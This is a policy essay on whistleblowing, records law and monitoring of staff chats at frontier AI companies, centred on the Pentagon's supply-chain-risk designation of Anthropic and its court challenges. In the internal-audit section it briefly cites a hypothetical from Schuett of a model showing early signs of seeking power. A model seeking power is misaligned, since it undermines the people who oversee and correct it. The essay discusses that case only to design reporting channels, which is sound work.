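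The court papers don't make clear what the Anthropic official meant. The remark could have been about whether Claude was reliable enough, whether the raid was legal, or something else. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that he had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid. In his memo justifying that action, Michael still counted the questioning of the operation against the company.

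This resembles a concern that reaches an agency before anyone has considered it properly, though here the message went through a business partner. A written note of the conversation might have calmed everyone down, or it might have made things worse if the official really had criticised the raid.

### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

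The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes, one for defence procurement and one for federal procurement generally. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

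Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What the statute covers | The risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | According to the majority, also a supplier that could manipulate its product without malice |
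| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes | No. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation was lawful |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, relied heavily on what officials had said. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memo about the company's hostility "through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. The Washington court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using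 Claude would "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge replied that Congress had written the law against threats like foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

The Washington court also gave weight to the conversation about the raid. Its opinion quotes a statement that the remark "led to alarm" at the Pentagon and its contractor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

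The other designation still applies to Anthropic for now, despite its win in California. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement, which may mean reporting where they use Claude and removing Claude from covered work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

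The case gives companies a reason to control what their staff say to officials and contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises businesses with federal contracts to limit discussions with the government about Anthropic, as far as possible, to a few well-informed employees. The advice is sensible, but following it strictly would also make it harder for an ordinary engineer to tell a customer that a model was unreliable.

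The dispute also drew in a memo that Amodei wrote to staff on 27 February, which described the safety measures in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The Information published the memo on 4 March, and Michael then cited the article in court. Judge Lin gave the article little weight because nothing suggested that officials had known about the memo when they made the designation. But executives who have seen a private memo used this way may be less frank with staff.

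The AI employees who backed Anthropic in the California court argued that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology. They said so publicly, but people whose projects depend on a government contract may not be willing to.

### What former officials may say to their old agencies

US law lets former officials stay in touch with their old colleagues but restricts attempts to influence them on an employer's behalf. For example, a Pentagon official who helps negotiate a contract with an AI company and then takes a job there may not contact the government to argue the company's side for as long as that contract lasts. If she did not work on the contract herself but it was under her authority in her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials are also barred from lobbying their old department on any subject for a cooling-off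 period, usually a year. Some retired generals and admirals face stricter rules.

These rules apply to Signal messages as well as formal letters. They mostly allow her to give advice inside the company, such as explaining how the Pentagon makes decisions, and to ask an old colleague how his children are. She must keep classified information secret for life.

The rules are less useful against the unrecorded requests described earlier, because they restrict only what a former official says to the government. If an old colleague still in government asks her to delay a report, he hasn't broken this law, and she hasn't either unless she tries to influence him in return. A company would need its own rule, such as requiring staff to forward any request from an official to a named person.

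The Army's reserve officers, by contrast, hold a government post and a company job at the same time. While on duty, they may not take part in government decisions that would affect their employer's finances.

### Official records and the 2025 Signal affair

When a federal official discusses government business with an AI company's employee on a private app, the official's messages may be government records. Under federal records laws, officials may use such an app for official business only if they copy the messages to an official account when they send them or forward a complete copy within 20 days. The employee has no similar duty under these laws, though a lawsuit or an investigation could require her company to keep its copy.

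In March 2025, Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a Signal group in which senior officials were discussing an attack on the Houthis in Yemen. Nolan reports in *Trump administration's use of disappearing Signal messages to discuss military strikes* that the group shared details of targets and timing, and that some messages were set to disappear after one week and others after four. A 2023 Defense Department memo had already banned using unmanaged apps for non-public information. In December 2025, the department's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken its rules by sending non-public information from his personal phone.

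If the vice president and the defence secretary didn't follow the rules on records, a company can't safely assume that a mid-level official will. Somebody who later wants to know whether an agency asked a company to delay a safety report may find that neither side has the message. The affair also shows that a group chat's privacy depends on who is in it, and apparently nobody in that group checked.

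If a government official saves messages from an AI company employee, the public can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold trade secrets and classified material, but if an employee complains about her managers to a friend in government, some of her words could still be published.

### Reporting a danger in classified work

Employees who report problems at an AI company may have better legal protection if the company has a government contract. Federal law bars defence contractors from retaliating against staff who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", or who report lawbreaking, gross waste or abuse of authority connected with a contract. A similar law covers contractors for civilian agencies. Most private-sector employees are unprotected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These laws partly fill that gap, although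 a court might expect the danger to have some connection with the contract.

Suppose an engineer finds that a model on a classified military system often confuses hospitals with barracks. She can tell a manager responsible for investigating such problems, the officials who oversee the contract, the Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress. If the company fires her, she can complain to the inspector general, and she can sue if the agency rejects her complaint or takes more than 210 days to decide.

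The law doesn't let an employee give classified details to anyone who isn't cleared to receive them. She can't describe a problem in classified work on her company's ordinary Slack, and she may not be able to tell the whole board, because companies can formally exclude some directors from classified information. It may therefore be proper for an agency to hear about a danger before the board does. She could still tell an uncleared director that a serious problem exists, if that fact isn't itself classified, and ask the company to find somebody cleared to look into it.

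The contractor laws don't cover work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The engineer can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the engineer can approach the committees herself after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely.

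An urgent concern has to be something like a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count. An engineer's report that a model is failing may therefore qualify, but her objection that AI should never choose targets probably doesn't. Separate rules bar an intelligence agency or its contractor from punishing her for a lawful report, including by revoking her security clearance, but she generally has to rely on the executive branch rather than a court to enforce them.

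Before an employee reports anything, she needs to know which facts are classified. The company's security officer can tell her, but asking may reveal her plan. She can instead contact an inspector general's hotline, as long as she leaves out the details until the office gives her a secure way to send them.

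## Should staff chats be logged, monitored or kept private?

AI companies should probably keep work messages for a limited time and let very few people open them. That would preserve evidence of a warning without showing everyone's conversations to managers. This approach depends on rules about access, though, and organisations with such rules have left large gaps in them. The main alternatives are to scan messages widely, which might catch more spies, or to delete them quickly, which would leave less to steal.

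### The case for logging and monitoring widely

The security argument has four steps:

1. A spy or thief inside a frontier developer could do enormous damage, and the company can't get stolen model weights back.
2. Limits on access don't stop someone whose job requires the access.
3. That person's messages may reveal what an access log can't, such as a plan to pass files to a rival.
4. The company should therefore keep all work messages and scan them routinely.

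The first two premises are well supported. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. The third is weaker, because a trained spy is unlikely to discuss a theft on Slack.

Wide monitoring picks up warnings as well as threats. In 2009, newspapers reported that scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accused the agency of approving unsafe medical devices. After another story in 2010, a manufacturer's lawyers complained about leaked information, and the agency began monitoring one of the scientists, Robert Smith. The House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a staff report for the Republicans Darrell Issa and Chuck Grassley, describes software that took a screenshot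 every five seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords for personal email and bank accounts. The agency later monitored four more scientists. It collected messages to their lawyers and to Congress, and drafts of whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins.

The monitoring never identified the leaker. The leak had already happened, and the software recorded only what the scientists did after monitoring began. Six months earlier, in a similar inquiry, the agency's IT staff had simply checked who had opened a memo and produced four names. In May 2012, a contractor put about 80,000 pages of the collected material on a public website, where they stayed for six days.

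An FDA spokesperson called the congressional report incomplete and denied that the agency had targeted messages to Congress or retaliated, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA defends itself against accusations its email snooping broke whistleblower laws*. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring Of Certain Employees* found that the agency had reasonable concerns about leaks but had not assessed the legal limits beforehand.

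Supporters of monitoring can reply that the FDA had no written policy and that a company could monitor much more narrowly, scanning for model weights or passwords leaving its systems and ignoring what people say about a release. Harvard University's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows automated tools to check outgoing email for things like credit card numbers, but says a person who wants to search for "questionable content" should get authorisation. This is a good defence of narrow scanning, but supporters who use it have to give up the third premise, because software that looks for a spy's plans has to examine what people say.

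### The case for keeping little

People who would keep little start from the dangers of the archive:

1. Nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a message once the last copy is gone.
2. Staff argue more frankly when a careless remark won't follow them for years.
3. Test results, incident reports and formal complaints already record what the company needs to remember.
4. The company should therefore delete ordinary chat within days or weeks.

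Deleting old messages limits what a hacker can steal, but it helps less if the hacker stays for a long time. Suppose one company keeps messages for three months and another keeps them for five years. A hacker who copies everything in one night gets three months of messages from the first company and 60 months from the second. A hacker who keeps copying unnoticed for a year gets 15 months from the first and 72 months from the second.

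The second premise is plausible, although the research on chilling effects mostly tested reminders of surveillance, not the deletion of messages. The third is doubtful at a company that does nearly everything on Slack, because an early warning may never appear anywhere else.

Quick deletion also suits a company with something to hide. Homewood and colleagues point out that an outside review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond may help to establish negligence in court. An old Slack thread could presumably do the same. A company that wants to hide that it was warned could therefore choose the same deletion policy as one that fears hackers, and give the same reasons for it.

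A defender of deletion could answer that the company should keep a dated record of each safety concern, give the employee a copy, and delete everything else. That would work if concerns reliably reached the record. But staff who think that discussing a concern in a busy chat thread counts as reporting it would lose their evidence when the thread was deleted.

### The case for a restricted archive

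The third position is that old messages can be valuable evidence and an archive of them is dangerous, but that a company can keep the messages and use rules and technical controls to stop almost everyone from opening the archive without a good reason.

Harvard wrote its rules on access to electronic information after administrators investigated the email accounts of resident deans without telling them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard measures on classroom privacy* (2015). Harvard's draft *Policy on Access to Electronic Information* (2014) requires a legitimate purpose, an accountable person to approve access, a limited search and adequate records. It also calls for notice in most cases and an oversight committee that includes faculty.

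Critics can object that these controls depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A company's executives could write the rules, appoint the person who approves searches and waive the rules in a crisis. Harvard's draft states that it gives nobody a right to sue if the university ignores it. Requiring approval for searches also wouldn't stop a hacker.

The company could partly address this objection by encrypting the archive and dividing the key between its security team and an independent team, so that neither could open it alone. Harvard doesn't do this, but the suggestion adds a standard security technique to its rules. It would prevent a rogue investigator, or a thief who copied only the archive, from reading the messages. A chief executive who could order both teams to cooperate would still have access, and recent messages would remain readable on Slack until the company moved them.

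### One warning under three policies

Suppose twelve former NSA analysts share a group chat. Nine now work at the same frontier developer, two for contractors and one at the Pentagon. A researcher in the group writes that a model the company supplied to an agency failed a safety test. Nobody reports this internally. Six months later, a regulator asks the company who knew. Assume that the message contained nothing classified, and that the company had no reason to expect the inquiry and so no legal duty to preserve the chat.

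Under the first policy, the group has to use Slack, and the company keeps every message indefinitely and scans them for sensitive subjects. Under the second, the company lets the group use Signal with messages set to disappear after one week. Under the third, the group uses Slack, but after 30 days the company moves the messages to the encrypted archive, which it clears after two years.

| | Log and monitor widely | Keep little | Log but restrict |
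|---|---|---|---|
| What survives of the chat after six months | Her message, the replies, the list of members and any alert from the scanning software | Only what a member saved, such as a screenshot | Her message, the replies and the list of members |
| Who could have identified her | The other 11 members, anyone able to export the chat and security staff who saw an alert | The other 11 members and anyone who saw one of their phones that week | The other 11 members, anyone able to export the chat in the first 30 days, then only people allowed to open the archive |
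| What a spy could obtain | Years of messages from the whole company | A week of messages from a hacked phone. A spy in the group could save everything | Up to 30 days of messages from Slack, and older ones only with both parts of the key |
| What a subpoena could obtain | All relevant messages | Almost nothing from the company, though members may have to testify or hand over saved copies | All relevant messages less than two years old |

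The test results should survive under all three policies, so the regulator can probably learn that the model failed. The chat adds evidence about who knew and when. Even a complete log is limited evidence of who knew, since a list of members shows only who could have read the message.

The regulator gets much the same evidence from the first and third policies. For the researcher, the main difference is that wide monitoring may bring her name to the security team's attention on the day she writes. It may also change the answer to the regulator's question, because if the software flagged her message and someone in security read it, the company knew about the failed test too. If the company then did nothing, its monitoring may have created evidence against it.

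The surviving message helps her only partly, because it proves that she noticed the failure and said so, but also that she told three people outside the company. If the regulator had asked after three years instead of six months, the restricted archive would have been empty too, like the Signal chat.

None of these policies protects her from the other members. The Pentagon official could tell his superiors within minutes, and federal records law may require him to save the message if it concerns official business. Both logging policies also depend on the group using Slack. Old colleagues who have talked on Signal for years may carry on there regardless of the policy, and the second column would then describe what happens.

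### How the rules for opening an archive can fail

Requiring a stated reason and approval makes someone responsible for each search. The University of California's *UC Electronic Communications Policy* (2005) normally requires a vice chancellor's written approval before anyone accesses communications without consent, and the vice chancellor can't delegate the decision to anyone more junior. The approval must cover only "the least perusal of contents" that will resolve the matter. At the FDA, nobody appears to have authorised the monitoring in writing. The head of the devices centre said the chief information officer had authorised it, but the officer recalled treating the centre's request as the authorisation.

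An approver can still grant every request. UC Santa Cruz's *Electronic Communications Annual Report* lists nine requests for access without consent in 2022–23, all of which the university granted. Perhaps every request was justified, or perhaps nobody examined them closely.

The exceptions to a rule requiring independent approval may matter more than who gives the approval. Harvard doesn't require independent approval when its lawyers request access in connection with threatened litigation or a government investigation. If an AI company copied this rule, its lawyers could get access to an employee's messages without independent approval once she threatened to sue over retaliation. Someone outside the legal department should therefore approve access in such cases, perhaps an outside lawyer appointed by the board.

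Security is another broad exception. According to the University of California's *Network security activities*, security monitoring may include the contents of messages, and routine monitoring doesn't require users' consent. Some faculty worry that Trellix, a newer security program, weakens the university's privacy rules. Daily Bruin (2025) reported that it collects file names, and also browser history when security staff consider it necessary. A company can't abolish this exception because hackers are a threat, but it could require separate approval when an investigator moves from examining a suspicious program to reading a named person's messages.

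A record of every search helps only if it also tracks copies of the messages. Under Harvard's draft, investigators must log the steps they take and give the log to the chief information officer. But an investigator could export a year of messages and then search the copy a hundred times on a laptop, and the log would show only the export. The FDA's collected documents passed through several organisations before the contractor put them online. A useful record would list who holds each copy and when they must delete it.

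Notifying people after a search gives them the chance to challenge it. Harvard lets the person who approves a search delay notice if it might compromise an investigation, or withhold it altogether, as long as they record the reason. An open-ended investigation could delay notice for years. One remedy would be to require notice within 90 days unless an independent person renews the delay.

Harvard's guidance treats an email as belonging to the accounts that hold it, so a person whom the email only discusses has no say over access to it. By similar reasoning, a company that found a researcher's warning in a colleague's account might notify the colleague but not the researcher. A notification rule for group chats would need to cover everyone whose messages the investigator read.

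A ban on searching contacts with lawyers and regulators would have prevented some of the worst intrusions at the FDA. The House Oversight Committee considered approval by senior officials insufficient, and its report recommended filtering out protected messages. Kerner (2018), in *Agency Monitoring Policies and Whistleblower Disclosures*, warned federal agencies that monitoring designed to target protected disclosures may be unlawful. Kerner led the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, and issued the memo after a request from POGO, a government watchdog group. POGO had also objected to posters that urged Energy Department staff to report signs of an insider threat without telling them they could still blow the whistle.

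A filter can exclude a regulator's email address, but it may miss a lawyer's personal account or a draft complaint that has no recipient yet. Kerner's concern also extended to federal employees' lawful contacts with the media, but a company that exempted every message to a journalist could hardly investigate leaks. A narrower ban on searching staff communications with lawyers, regulators and legislators seems more realistic.

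The congressional report recommended that agencies not keep protected messages "for any reason". Deleting them could destroy evidence an employee later needs. A company could instead seal the messages and let only a court or the employee's lawyer open them.

Fixed deletion dates limit what a thief can take, but a company has to suspend deletion when it expects a lawsuit, and a large AI company may always be expecting one. At Harvard, most of the recent requests are to preserve information, mainly for legal reasons. Someone should check regularly whether each suspension is still needed, or the two-year archive will slowly become permanent.

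### What published counts can tell staff

Harvard's oversight committee has published unusually detailed figures. These come from Harvard University's *Electronic Communications Policy Oversight Committee*:

| Fiscal year | All searches | Legal process and litigation | Misconduct investigations | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| 2015 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2016 | 51 | 18 | 5 | 28 |
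| 2017 | 51 | 32 | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 39 | 31 | 3 | 5 |

Misconduct searches fell, but legal searches rose from 28% of the total to 79%, and many of these probably needed no independent approval. The committee thought better handling of departing staff's data explained some of the shift. It also thought the rise in 2016 reflected better record-keeping rather than more searching. By 2023 the total had reached 124 requests, and the committee's later summaries describe trends without giving totals.

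A count of searches also doesn't distinguish a search of one mailbox from a search of a thousand. An AI company could publish how many people each search covered, how many requests the approver refused, and how many of the people searched had recently raised a safety concern. The last figure would be the most useful to a nervous employee. At a small company it could also identify individual employees, so the company might have to combine figures from several years or give the details only to the board.

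Publishing too much detail about searches could also help a spy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies confidentially report to regulators most of the evidence about their defences against insiders. Companies could report the details of searches the same way and still publish the totals.

### Internal audit as an independent contact

Most of these safeguards need someone who can refuse an executive's request. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of senior management. The team could also receive whistleblowers' reports. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The team could take the case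 to the board and advise the engineer on protecting herself, while keeping sensitive details inside the company.

This would give the researcher in the group chat a better place to report the failed test. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and that the extra checks could delay a release. He argues that a delay caused by a serious flaw may benefit the company too.

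Internal audit could also hold the second part of the archive key, although Schuett's proposal does not include this. An auditor who heard an employee's concern would have a conflict of interest if they later had to approve a search for her messages. Different people would have to do the two jobs, and the one approving searches should not see the confidential reports.

An ethics board is another possible contact. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, call the idea promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". Staff would have to trust the board, and it would need a member with experience of whistleblowing. It would also have to last, because an employee who confided in a board that closed or lost most of its members might lose her contact when she needed help. Google closed an outside AI council a week after announcing it in 2019, and nine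 of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022.

Outside evaluators would be harder for executives to influence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work continuously inside frontier developers, with about the same access as staff who do similar work. They would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to government if those routes failed. The paper lists messaging channels among the things evaluators might see. Reading staff messages could help them find a warning that managers had missed, though private interviews would intrude less.

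An interview can expose a whistleblower if she is the only person who asks for one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which discusses how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty, suggests that all staff visit the inspectors for the same length of time. They would go in person because encryption doesn't help an employee whose computer is compromised. The paper acknowledges that interviewing everyone may be impractical at companies with around 100,000 employees. An internal auditor could do this on a smaller scale by spending 20 minutes alone with every member of a team that tests models for the government.

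An employee may need advice before deciding whether to report anything. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. They recommend that a government programme for AI whistleblowers offer advice, anonymous reporting, protection and financial rewards. Everyone they studied did speak up, so the cases are weaker evidence about what would persuade someone who stayed silent.

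### Rules for groups that include outsiders

An archive is little help when staff chat on private phones, so a company would need rules about conduct instead. The four rules considered below combine ideas from records law, conflict-of-interest policies and the cases of official pressure on AI companies, and are not one organisation's proposal.

A company could ban staff from acting on official requests that arrive in private apps. An employee who received one would forward it to a named person at the company and give the official that person's address. This would take little effort and would leave a record. But the company can't stop the official from telephoning or hinting instead, and if the official is an old friend, the employee might not want to get them into trouble. The rule would still give the employee a polite excuse for refusing.

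The group could agree that anyone who reads about a serious danger must make sure somebody reports it through a formal channel within, say, two days. In the worked example, this would help the regulator more than any rule about storage, because a dated internal report would show which responsible person knew about the danger.

The rule might also discourage the researcher from mentioning the failed test, because a colleague could report it against her wishes and reveal that she had told outsiders. To reduce that risk, the company could let colleagues report the facts without her name, and promise not to punish good-faith slips that somebody promptly corrects. It couldn't extend that promise to classified information, because the law controls that.

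Somebody must then deal with the concern. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led AI project, calls for a way to resolve concerns as well as report them. It also proposes protecting people who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover a researcher who couldn't yet prove that the failed test was dangerous.

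If staff disclosed their past jobs and current outside interests, the company could spot a conflict before it affected a decision. Someone negotiating a Pentagon contract might have to declare that she used to work for the office buying the model, is still in the military reserve or owns shares in a contractor. These declarations would soon go out of date, and secrecy rules could prevent some people from completing them. They could also cast suspicion on veterans while missing a colleague whose brother runs the agency. The company should therefore ask the same questions of everyone who can influence a government deal, whatever their background, and not ask other staff.

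### Would a membership register deter dissent?

A membership register would list the chats that include outsiders and the people in them. It could show that a former colleague now works at the Pentagon, or that an executive is in a private chat with the official who reviews the company's models. After a leak, it could help investigators identify who had contact with the agency.

That last use is why a register would probably deter dissent. Suppose 40 employees knew about the failed test and the agency then heard of it. If the register showed that five of them shared a chat with officials, suspicion would narrow to those five, even if the agency had learned of the failure from someone else. Employees could foresee this and leave the chat, or stay and say less. In Granovetter's model, a few people becoming more cautious can stop others from speaking. No study appears to have tested such a register,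 so the size of the effect is unknown.

The register would also miss the people it was most meant to catch, because a spy would not list his handler, even though an honest employee would list her reunion group. If it also covered staff-only chats, it could look like unlawful spying on employees organising over working conditions.

A company could limit the register to people who approve government contracts or model releases, since their private contacts could do the most damage, and have internal audit keep it instead of the security team. An executive might still demand to see the register during a leak inquiry, so the company would need to ban that use in advance and let only the board make exceptions.

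For everyone else, the members of a chat could keep the list themselves, in a pinned message that gives each person's current employer. Anyone who changed jobs would have to update it or leave. Before she wrote about the failed test, the researcher would then see that one of her eleven readers worked at the Pentagon, and her managers wouldn't need to know that the group existed.
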